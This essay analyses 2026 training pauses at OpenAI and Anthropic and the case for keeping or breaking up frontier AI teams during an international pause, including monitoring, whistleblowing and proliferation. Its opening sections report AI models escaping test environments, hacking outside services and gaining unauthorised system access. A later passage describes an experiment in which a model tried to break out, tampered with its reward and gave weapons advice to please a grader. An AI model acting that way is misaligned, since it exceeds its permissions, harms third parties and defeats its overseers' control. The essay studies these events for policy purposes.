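OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training in 2026. Each company acted voluntarily and on its own, and most of the halts lasted weeks, but they are the only cases so far of frontier teams having part of their main work suspended.

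OpenAI's first pause came after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Many jobs involving Astra, its next model, also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*, chief executive Sam Altman told TIME that the company had redirected a significant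 number of researchers and significant computing power to alignment and monitoring, but he gave no headcount.

The second pause came in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* set out stronger containment measures and turned to resuming frontier training. These dates suggest the pause lasted about four weeks.

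Anthropic's largest known transfer of staff came before its own incidents. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a drive to strengthen security in early April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules on which a model trains) for about a month, and asked the people who had built them to test and repair them during that time.

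On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It then paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, when the company disclosed the pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) concluded that both companies were slowing parts of their work but neither was stopping.

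The longest halt was still under way in early December. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

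| Pause | What stopped | Length | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to reinforcement learning environments; most new product features | About a month for the environments; until early summer for most reassigned teams | About 150 product engineers and some researchers moved to security and related work |
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models; the largest planned run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Some researchers moved to alignment and monitoring |
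| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Built and installed a monitoring system |
| OpenAI, from late September | Training of the latest models | About four weeks | Strengthened and attacked its own containment |
| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | Work on security and alignment |

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, reads Amodei's essay as also describing a shift of a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Another commenter, Archimedes, wonders whether Anthropic had finished one round of pre-training and would have turned to post-training anyway. If so, the delay took little work away from anyone and would be a poor guide to how a team behaves when its work really stops.

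These episodes show that a frontier company can quickly find useful permitted work for its staff. Anthropic moved product engineers and even pre-training researchers to security within weeks, and its return criteria gave them a reason to finish the new job properly. But 150 engineers is only about 3 per cent of the company's roughly 5,000 employees by the autumn, and security happened to be short of staff. Nobody has yet had to find several years of worthwhile work for most of a company's capabilities researchers.

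We can learn very little about years-long pauses from weeks-long ones. At the slower of the two factory forgetting rates, a team would lose about 6 per cent of its experience in six weeks, compared with 77 per cent in three years. Staff also knew their old work would resume soon, so they had little reason to leave. And the companies chose their own dates, scope and conditions for resuming. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called the changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Amodei doesn't regard his company's delay as a model for a longer halt, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

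### Alignment research and the standing reserve

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It is the most obvious job for idle capabilities researchers, and also the one that would keep them most ready to resume their old work.

Safety research fairly clearly needs more people. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stay in force until developers can build superintelligence safely, so the length of the pause depends partly on how fast that research moves. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that progress takes time and that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. It expects AI systems to take over much of the work, but argues that the time available would still matter. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) similarly urged companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention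 could keep up, and to use the time well. A pause that sent thousands of specialists home would waste much of that time.

Capabilities researchers also have skills that alignment experiments need. Anthropic describes one experiment in which it deliberately trained a large model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments where models had cheated, or could have. In simulated situations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment supports the company's view that flawed training tasks contribute to dangerous behaviour. It required people who knew how to run reinforcement learning on a large model.

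That is also the reason for suspicion, because the staff who ran this experiment were practising much of what they would need to train a more capable model. Their results may also be useful for training one, since a model learns a task better from a reward it can't cheat. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that models could game. Repairing them should make later models both safer and more capable. An older example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide training. It grew partly out of safety research and later made chatbots commercially successful.

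A rival government could therefore regard a thousand former capabilities researchers doing alignment work as a reserve ready to return to capabilities work, even if it didn't think anyone was lying. The American weapons laboratories did maintain old warheads, but they also retained the people who could resume testing. Companies would also have reason to steer staff towards the permitted projects closest to the frontier, since those would interest staff most and be the most valuable when the pause ended.

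The strength of this objection to redeployment depends on the project. Studying an existing model's internal workings or testing it for dangerous behaviour requires no large training run. Monitoring could occupy many infrastructure engineers, because existing models would stay in service. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. All this work would keep people useful and employed while their skill at pre-training faded. Experiments that train large models are more sensitive, and the larger experiments would exceed the draft treaty's cap on post-training and need an exemption.

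Some opponents of a pause object that alignment researchers would have only outdated systems to study and would learn little about dangerous future ones. This worry is serious if a pause lasts many years, but it is weaker at the start, because dozens of models above the draft's training cap already exist and researchers understand none of them well.

A government that wanted the safety research without the full reserve could ask employers to keep their staff but split up the teams. A few experienced reinforcement learning specialists could run the approved training experiments. The pre-training researchers, whose skills matter most for a breakout, could join separate groups working on evaluations, security or the study of existing models, as some of Anthropic's did for a few months in 2026. They would keep their employer and salary, and inspectors would still know where to find them, but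 they would no longer work daily with the colleagues they would need for a new run. A company could reunite its teams within weeks, so splitting them up would lengthen breakout time much less than real dispersal would.

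## Watching an idle team and watching scattered individuals

The usual argument for keeping a frontier team together is that inspectors can monitor one employer more easily than hundreds of people in unrelated jobs. A team is easy to monitor if inspectors can see most of what it does, at a reasonable cost, without prying too far into private lives or company secrets. An intact team is easy to monitor in this sense as long as its government wants the inspectors there.

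An idle team should be the easiest to watch. It runs no training and writes little research code, so a large experiment would stand out. A team that had switched to alignment research would be harder to watch, because some of its permitted experiments would look much like forbidden ones.

### What inspectors could use

Scher lists 28 ways to check, or at least encourage, compliance with limits on AI research. Twelve apply to declared organisations, which have accepted monitoring and told inspectors that they are capable of doing restricted research. Eight are meant to find or prevent covert projects, five to check how the owners of declared chips use them, and three to stop capable models and methods from spreading. The table covers those most relevant to deciding whether to keep a team together.

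| Mechanism | Whom it reaches | What inspectors learn | Cost and intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident auditors | Declared organisations | What staff do each day, and who is missing | Full-time inspectors at each site, who may see trade secrets |
| AI-assisted code review | Declared organisations | Whether code and experiment logs contain restricted research | Needs development; could keep the code itself private |
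| Record-keeping | Declared organisations | Meeting notes, code changes and chip use, on request | Cheaper than auditors, but weaker evidence |
| Signed staff attestations | Declared organisations | Whether several employees will state in writing that no restricted research is under way | Very cheap; weak against a skilled violator |
| Interviews | Individuals too | What people say they have been working on | Modest cost; usually needs the host country's consent |
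| Whistleblower rewards | Individuals too | What insiders choose to report | Little intrusion; needs staff to sort the tips |
| Intelligence gathering | Individuals too | Communications, payments, hiring and chip rentals | Expensive, secret and highly intrusive |

There is a precedent for resident auditors in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who works beside a team of 150 people can notice when several of them are missing, as well as when an experiment looks suspicious.

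Code review is a newer method, in which an AI system would read a company's code, logs and research documents and report to inspectors only whether it had found restricted research. Software companies already use similar tools to find bugs. Scher thinks automated checks like this would be the best way to monitor declared organisations. But inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code, and that the reviewing system was good at the job and hard to fool.

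Most of these checks end when someone leaves the company. If a pre-training researcher becomes a physics teacher, there is no training code to review, and the school has no reason to host an auditor. Scher would extend a few of the checks, including monitoring software on work devices, to high-risk individuals. A bank that hired a former AI researcher might well object to international inspectors monitoring that person's work laptop.

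Interviews could continue after people scatter, and they need not cost much. Fifty inspectors, each holding four interviews a week for fifty weeks, could interview 5,000 specialists twice a year, with added expenses for translators and travel. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. It recommends holding the interviews in neutral places and guaranteeing asylum to people who report violations.

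Scattered researchers would be harder to find and get access to, which is one argument for official lists of named specialists. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they inspect, but a scattered researcher may not work at any facility that a treaty covers.

Intelligence agencies don't need permission, so they are an important tool against projects that nobody has declared. They could concentrate on a few sites and a few hundred people if a team stayed intact, but if it scattered they might have to spend years following thousands of private individuals, most of whom had done nothing wrong. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He also lists lie detection, though scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

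### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

Interviews and whistleblower programmes both rely on the difficulty of getting a large group to lie or stay silent together, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A simple formula shows why size matters. If each of *n* people independently reports a violation with probability *p*, the chance of at least one report is

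P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

because everyone has to stay silent for the secret to hold. With *p* at 2 per cent, the chance is about 87 per cent for 100 people and 18 per cent for 10.

On these numbers, dispersal looks bad for monitoring. If the 100 people split into ten groups of ten and every group broke the rules, inspectors would still have an 87 per cent chance of hearing about at least one group, but on average about eight of the ten would go unreported.

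Nobody has measured *p* for AI researchers, and 2 per cent may be much too high. Grimes (2016) used a similar formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to argue that large scientific conspiracies could not stay secret for long. He estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from men with syphilis, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. The highest is roughly one eightieth of 2 per cent.

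Grimes deliberately kept his estimate low. For PRISM he assumed that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew the secret. If only 300 people had known, his method would give about 0.04 per cent a year, which is still only a fiftieth of 2 per cent. But he could use only secrets that came out, and including groups that never leaked would lower the estimate.

A well-designed programme might raise *p* considerably. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees should regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, where they could speak privately and compare their employer's declarations with what they know. An employee who had not recognised a violation might still notice that a declaration was wrong.

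The formula's other weakness is that people on the same team don't decide independently. They may share a strong loyalty to the employer or the same fear of what would happen to anyone who spoke. Suppose there is an even chance that a team is so loyal or frightened that nobody would ever report, and otherwise each member has a 4 per cent chance of doing so. The average is still 2 per cent, but the results are very different:

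| Assumption | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person has a 2% chance, independently | 18% | 87% | Over 99% |
| Half the time nobody would report; otherwise each person has a 4% chance | 17% | 49% | 50% |
| Each person has Grimes's highest yearly chance, independently | 0.2% | 2% | 22% |

In the second row, adding people can never raise the chance of a report above 50 per cent. A team of 100 is still easier to monitor than a team of 10, but by much less than the simple formula implies. Keeping a team together may also make this problem worse, because its members still share an employer, friends and perhaps a belief that their country needs the work.

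### What 30 whistleblowers did

Beri and Baker (2026) drew the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 77 per cent first reported while still employed there. These figures favour monitoring through current staff. A researcher who left two years ago may be freer to talk but is less likely to know what the old team is doing now.

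Organisations retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent of the whistleblowers (the range allows for cases with missing information). About half of the whistleblowers suffered damage to their careers, and four received death threats. Fear of retaliation discouraged reporting in at least 43 per cent of cases, and social pressure did so in at least 47 per cent. Both could be strong in AI, which Beri and Baker describe as a relatively tight-knit field with lucrative careers to lose.

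At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, while only 27 per cent had a financial one. These figures don't show that rewards are useless, because only four people reported through an official process that could have paid them.

In the 19 whistleblowing cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. Most whistleblowers reported it within a year of discovering it, so much of that time probably passed before anyone willing to speak knew about it, or after they had reported it. If a violator of a training pause could reach a dangerous capability in months, a report on that schedule would come too late.

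Beri and Baker acknowledge the limits of their sample. It includes famous cases in which the report succeeded, but nobody who saw wrongdoing and stayed silent, so it can't be used to estimate *p*. Most of the organisations also had more than 10,000 employees, so they are a poor guide to what ten people in a small laboratory would do.

Even a true report doesn't guarantee that inspectors will catch the violator. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Inspectors for a training pause would need enough staff to quickly find an important report among many mistaken or malicious ones.

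### When the government is the violator

All the checks that depend on a declared organisation work only if its government lets inspectors do their jobs. If the government ordered the violation, it can refuse entry to auditors, and an employee who wants to report it has to defy the state. Scher proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which would help, but they would still have to get out of the country.

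For a government that means to cheat, an intact team is a ready-made covert project that needs only new orders.

Iran kept part of its nuclear weapons workforce together, which worried other governments. It suspended Amad, its organised weapons programme, in 2003. A US State Department statement in Iran Watch's *U.S. Sanctions Related to Iranian Nuclear-Related Research with Potential Military Applications* (2025) calls SPND, a later defence research organisation, Amad's direct successor. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Iran Stands Ready to Restart Nuclear Weapons Program*, an unnamed State Department official describes SPND as "a way for them to keep the gang together" so that Iran could rebuild the programme if it chose. The official was defending new sanctions and had reason to stress the danger, but other evidence also points to continuity. The Institute for Science and International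 Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12 Day War* examines eleven scientists from an Israeli military list of those it targeted in 2025. Nine had worked on Amad, and all eleven had ties to SPND. Israel presumably chose them for their weapons expertise, so the list can't show what share of Amad's staff stayed.

Foreign governments therefore knew the organisation's name, its leader and many of its members, but much less about what those people were doing. According to the Institute's *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, international inspectors still couldn't reach relevant military sites or personnel almost three years after the 2015 nuclear deal took effect. An intact team is easy to identify, but that is of limited use if its government keeps inspectors out.

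A government whose team had scattered would have to rehire people, which would leave traces. Recruiters would approach people who might refuse, new staff would leave their jobs and perhaps move house, and somebody would have to pay them. Scher's catalogue includes watching for unusual hiring and running sting operations against recruitment. If half of those approached refused, a project would have to approach 200 researchers to hire 100. The 100 who refused would have much less reason than the recruits to keep the secret, although they might know very little about it.

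How well dispersal works depends on where people go. A government can find its own citizens through tax and employment records, so moving a team's members to ten companies in the same city might delay rehiring them by only a few weeks. Rehiring would be slower and easier to notice if they had settled in other countries or in careers they didn't want to leave.

A covert state project also has witnesses outside the research team. Baker and colleagues point out that builders, maintenance workers, chip and energy suppliers, and finance staff could know something about a hidden data centre. These people matter more as AI systems take over research. If automation cut a project's research staff from 100 to 10, the chance that at least one researcher would report the project would fall from 87 to 18 per cent under the simple formula, but people would still have to build and run the site.

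The site itself may be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that even hidden facilities with the computing power of 10,000 or 100,000 H100 chips can't be ruled out with full confidence, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A comment on AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes that forecasting group's estimate that China could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before an agreement. The group says it remains very uncertain about covert projects. If a state can hide that much hardware, the need to assemble a team is one of the few other things that could slow it down.

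### What a few people could do with eight chips

Small groups would have much less computing power, but they might not need much to make progress. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett read the original papers on 36 pre-training innovations and estimated how much computation the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. A quarter of the innovations used almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without a large training run.

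The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from experiments that used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 running at full speed could do that much arithmetic in about eleven hours.

A pause that relies on counting chips could miss small groups. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A group with eight could therefore own them legally and without monitoring, even while doing research the treaty bans. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

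Barnett's figures probably understate how much computation a frontier developer uses to find good methods. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and the first paper on an idea often doesn't test it at full scale. He also had to leave out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the amount needed grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which a small group would find much harder to buy or hide.

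A good idea may also be of little use to people without much computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed or replaced individual improvements in small models and measured how much more computation each model then needed to do equally well. At small scales, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get larger, above all the Transformer. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations.

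*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that this pattern may not last through a long pause. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their computing budgets kept growing. If a treaty held those budgets down for years, they might look for methods that get more out of small ones. Barnett makes a similar point about scarcity. So the longer a pause lasts, the less reassured inspectors should be by the past weakness of small-scale research.

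For now, ten skilled people with eight H100s could plausibly discover something useful but couldn't use it to train a frontier model themselves. At full speed, their chips would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's upper limit for a training run, and about twelve to match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The group would be most dangerous if it passed its methods to somebody with more chips. Scher proposes checking the training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which could stop a group from using its discovery there. These checks wouldn't help if the group sold its discovery to a government with a hidden data centre.

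### Choosing by the likely violator

If the main worry is a known company that generally obeys the law, keeping the team intact is the better choice. Auditors and code review could catch both deliberate violations and honest mistakes about what the rules allow, and the company would have too much to lose by throwing the auditors out.

Keeping a team together helps less if the worry is a few individuals working on their own. People who stay in a monitored job still have less time and freedom for a private project, and dispersal creates more small groups that inspectors would have to find one by one. But even a well-monitored company can't vouch for what its former staff do with a few chips, and inspectors would depend heavily on whistleblowers to find out.

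The strongest reason to break teams up is the risk that a government would use an intact team for a state project, particularly where it restricts inspectors' access. Where access is good, an intact team is less useful for secret work because inspectors would notice if a large part of it disappeared. The government could still expel the inspectors and restart training openly. Other countries would know at once but might have little time to respond.

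The United States and China would probably disagree about which of these cases they were in. Each would tend to see its own companies as law-abiding employers and the other's as potential state projects. An agreement could get round this by letting a company keep its frontier team together only while foreign auditors worked on site and could interview any member in private.

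## Where know-how goes when a team breaks up

The usual objection to breaking up a frontier team is that its members would carry dangerous knowledge with them. The harm depends on where they go. Some would leave AI altogether, and their skill would slowly fade. Others would join lawful employers that inspectors can see, such as hospitals or drug companies. A few might join a government that never signed the agreement, or a covert project in a country that did. Only this last kind of move is proliferation in the strict sense, the spread of a dangerous capability to somebody new.

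So far, AI know-how has mostly moved between lawful employers. Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*, reports that Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was in talks to raise $200 million for a drug-discovery company that had no name or product yet. Know-how left OpenAI, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues encourages AI research on drugs, so governments would probably welcome a move like this during a training pause.

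### Companies founded by people who left

The best-known departure from a frontier laboratory produced Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and the first group to leave reportedly numbered up to about fifteen. The company released its first model, Claude, in March 2023 and, a year later, a version that scored above OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the tests Anthropic published. Catching up therefore took about three years. It also took roughly $700 million by the spring of 2022 and several billion dollars more after that, mostly from Amazon and Google.

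Other founders with similar backgrounds did less well. David Luan, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model, had worked at OpenAI and Google before he co-founded Adept, which released only small models. When Amazon hired Luan and some of his colleagues in 2024, Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money.

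| Company | Where founders had worked | Money raised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI | About $700 million in its first 16 months, then billions | Competitive model after about three years |
| Inflection (2022) | DeepMind and elsewhere | About $1.5 billion | Came close to GPT-4 on its own tests; Microsoft hired most of the staff in 2024 |
| Adept (2022) | OpenAI and Google | About $415 million | Small models only; Amazon hired the founders in 2024 |
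| xAI (2023) | DeepMind, OpenAI and others | About $12 billion by the end of 2024 | Competitive model after about two years |
| Thinking Machines (2025) | OpenAI | About $2 billion in its first round | Lost several founders and researchers to OpenAI within a year |

Inflection and Adept had experienced founders too, so experience wasn't enough. The two companies that clearly caught up also had billions of dollars to spend on chips and staff. Five companies are a small sample, though, and Inflection might have caught up if Microsoft had not hired its team.

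Far more money has been available since. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 new research-led laboratories that raised $40 billion in three years, nearly $1 billion each on average. Radical is an investor with an interest in making the trend look important, but individual cases support it. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reports that Discovery Loop, co-founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round, more than Anthropic raised in its whole first year. Some researchers leave as a group. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reports on former members of the team behind Genie, Google DeepMind's system for generating interactive worlds. If people keep more of their ability when they move with colleagues, as Groysberg and colleagues found among share analysts, group moves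 like this one carry more know-how than the same number of people leaving separately.

Know-how also returns to established laboratories when people leave start-ups. Several people left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026, including co-founder Barret Zoph. Fortune (2026) took their departures as a sign of how hard it is for new general-purpose laboratories to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

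### What the record would look like if chips were scarce

All these founders could use investors' money to buy or rent chips, which were available to almost anyone in their countries who could pay. A training pause that limited access to chips would take that option away.

Two researchers who had left Anthropic after barely a year founded Mirendil to sell self-improving AI and raised $200 million, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026). At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that would have bought about 6,400 chips, but the draft treaty would limit the founders to clusters of 16 outside a monitored facility. Mirendil has since raised another $1 billion, as EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) reports, which wouldn't have helped much under the treaty either. The treaty would probably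 also make its line of business illegal.

US restrictions on selling the best AI chips to China, in place since 2022, have been one partial test of what happens when chips are hard to get. Fortune notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI still built models competitive with those of the three leading laboratories. The two companies also drew on a different pool of talent, so a country can reach the frontier without hiring many people from the American leaders. But the restrictions were far looser than a pause would be. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules, 128 times as many as the draft treaty would allow in an unmonitored cluster.

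AI's record therefore supports the claim that people who leave a lab can help build a rival frontier laboratory when chips are plentiful. It is much weaker evidence of what they could do for a covert project with few chips. The people in that record also resigned, usually for something better. During a pause, many would leave because their employer had no work for them, and the closest precedent for that comes from South Africa.

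### The South African layoffs

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. President F. W. de Klerk halted the programme in late 1989, but most of the staff didn't lose their jobs at once. The state arms company, Armscor, kept many of them to take the bombs apart and tried to convert their plant, Advena, to commercial work. Armscor made the first large layoffs in 1991. The last came in 1993, when the plant closed under a new state company, Denel.

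Estimates of how many people were involved in South Africa's nuclear weapons programme vary. The Institute for Science and International Security gives 300 staff in 1989, about half of them working directly on weapons. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) gives about 1,000 over the programme's whole life. *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (André Buys, University of Pretoria, 2007), the main study of what became of them, puts the lifetime total at about 400. Buys left out uranium enrichment staff and others only indirectly involved, which may explain much of the gap between the two lifetime totals.

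Until April 1992 Armscor paid severance of one week's salary for each year of service, or about seven weeks' pay for the average employee. Denel later paid two weeks for each year. Half the people who became unemployed were out of work for six months or more. Many felt that they deserved better terms than other arms workers, and some believed that the government had set aside money for them and that management had spent it on converting the plant.

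In March 1994, 16 former employees threatened to sell information about the programme to the highest bidder unless they received better severance packages. They wanted more than $1 million in total, or over $60,000 each. Armscor went to court to silence them, and they dropped the threat. A US Defense Intelligence Agency telegram, *South Africa* (1994), relayed local press reports that the group had also threatened to expose foreign suppliers and had offered to build bombs for anyone who would guarantee their salaries.

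According to the telegram, the 16 came from a weapons facility of the Atomic Energy Corporation, but Buys places them at Advena, which belonged to Denel by then. Some of the group later told Buys that the threat was a bluff and that they had never seriously considered giving away secrets. That may be true, but they were unlikely to admit to planning a serious crime.

Buys surveyed former staff in 2004 and received usable answers from 118. Immediately after leaving, 35 per cent joined another firm, 32 per cent transferred within the state nuclear and arms groups, and 26 per cent became unemployed. The rest retired or started businesses. About 37 per cent said their next job used only their basic training or none of their weapons experience. Most of the skill stayed with lawful employers, and much of it went unused.

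What people did next depended heavily on how they left. Of those who resigned, 90 per cent went straight to another firm or started their own. Of those whom the company laid off or retired, 63 per cent became unemployed or stayed retired. Buys reports that 71 per cent of the laid-off staff were "very dissatisfied", but his satisfaction score counts lost income and months of unemployment as dissatisfaction, so unemployment itself lowers the score. As a more direct measure, almost half of the laid-off staff considered their severance package unfair.

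As far as Buys could discover, none of the former weapons staff helped another country build a bomb. He found this surprising because so many had suffered financially. His suggested explanations include the law, the staff's habit of secrecy, their political views and how little each person knew. Only four respondents had received foreign job offers in nuclear or arms work. But people who had helped a foreign programme would be unlikely to return a questionnaire about it, and only one person on the mailing list had an overseas address.

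The clearest case of harm involved Johan Meyer, who had worked in South Africa's uranium enrichment programme but wasn't in the group Buys studied. In 2004 police raided his engineering firm and found equipment designed to feed gas into 1,000 centrifuges and process the enriched uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. The equipment was for Libya, ordered through the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Meyer admitted knowing that the system was for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said he didn't know which country wanted it. According to DW, the German engineer Gerhard Wisser was paid one million euros to find a South African firm for the job, and gave the contract to Meyer, an old friend.

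Meyer was not among those who lost their jobs when the bomb programme ended. Buys says he resigned in 1980 and then supplied piping to the enrichment plants as a contractor, although the Los Angeles Times reports that he worked in the programme during the 1980s.

### How many would carry on after the work became a crime

Scher guesses that criminalisation would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If the starting point is the 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies, roughly the equivalent of 50 to 500 full-time researchers might continue. That range includes the 150 people with whom Luan thought he could build a frontier model. If the starting number is 20,000, which would fit Scher's view that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant, the equivalent of 200 to 2,000 would remain.

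The same amount of effort can come from very different numbers of people, however. Ten per cent of the effort could mean 500 people working full time in secret, or 5,000 people each spending half a day a week on banned research. The full-time group would be much more dangerous, because its members could work together on one project. Fifty people in one building with a hidden cluster would also worry inspectors more than 500 in different countries who had never met.

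Scher says the estimate depends heavily on how credible enforcement is. He reasons that most people and companies obey the law, partly because they fear punishment, and that investors would also avoid research that had become illegal and shameful. These pressures work well against a start-up that needs to raise $200 million in public, but badly against a state project, whose staff would have their own government's protection and money. The draft treaty also leaves penalties to each country, so a determined researcher could move to wherever the law was weakest.

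Criminal law would deter cautious people first, so those who carried on would tend to have strong convictions, few other prospects or a government behind them.

South Africa's experience provides a loose check on the figure. In August 1993 the country made any involvement by its citizens in developing nuclear weapons a crime, and Buys found no former weapons staff who had taken part in proliferation. Even if he missed no cases among his 400 people, the true risk could have been as high as one in 134 per person, which would still leave about a one-in-twenty chance of no cases. The same risk among 5,000 AI specialists would mean about 37 people, not far below the bottom of Scher's range. This record is reassuring, but the group was too small to rule out a few dozen AI specialists joining covert projects.

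### Testing the proliferation argument

The argument that dispersal would cause proliferation has four premises:

1. Some leavers carry knowledge that a violator could use.
2. One or a few of them are enough to make a difference.
3. The violator has the chips to use what they know.
4. The violator is harder to watch than their old employer was.

All four have to hold for the same people and the same violator.

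There is good evidence that some people who leave a team take usable knowledge with them. Investors have repeatedly paid enormous sums for people with no product, although perhaps partly for their famous names. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that capabilities researchers who left a paused laboratory would probably speed up its rivals. The post was about one company pausing while others carried on, whereas an international pause would stop most of those rivals too. A commenter replied that such people are scarce only because few have ever had access to large clusters, and that tens of thousands more would soon learn. During a pause, newcomers couldn't learn by using large clusters, so experienced people would remain scarce. If the pause also froze research, their secrets would go out of date more slowly.

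Not everyone on a frontier team has knowledge like this. In Buys's survey, only 26 per cent said they had skills so specific to the weapons programme that they became obsolete when it ended. The equivalent share for an AI team is unknown, but someone who evaluates finished models has much less to offer a covert project than someone who has led pre-training.

The risk depends heavily on how many specialists a covert project needs. Suppose that each of 5,000 scattered specialists independently has a one in a thousand chance of joining one. The chance that at least one joins is over 99 per cent, but the chance that ten or more do is only about 3 per cent. If a single specialist can make a covert project succeed, dispersal on this scale is almost certain to cause trouble. If it takes ten, trouble is unlikely unless recruiters bring in whole groups of friends.

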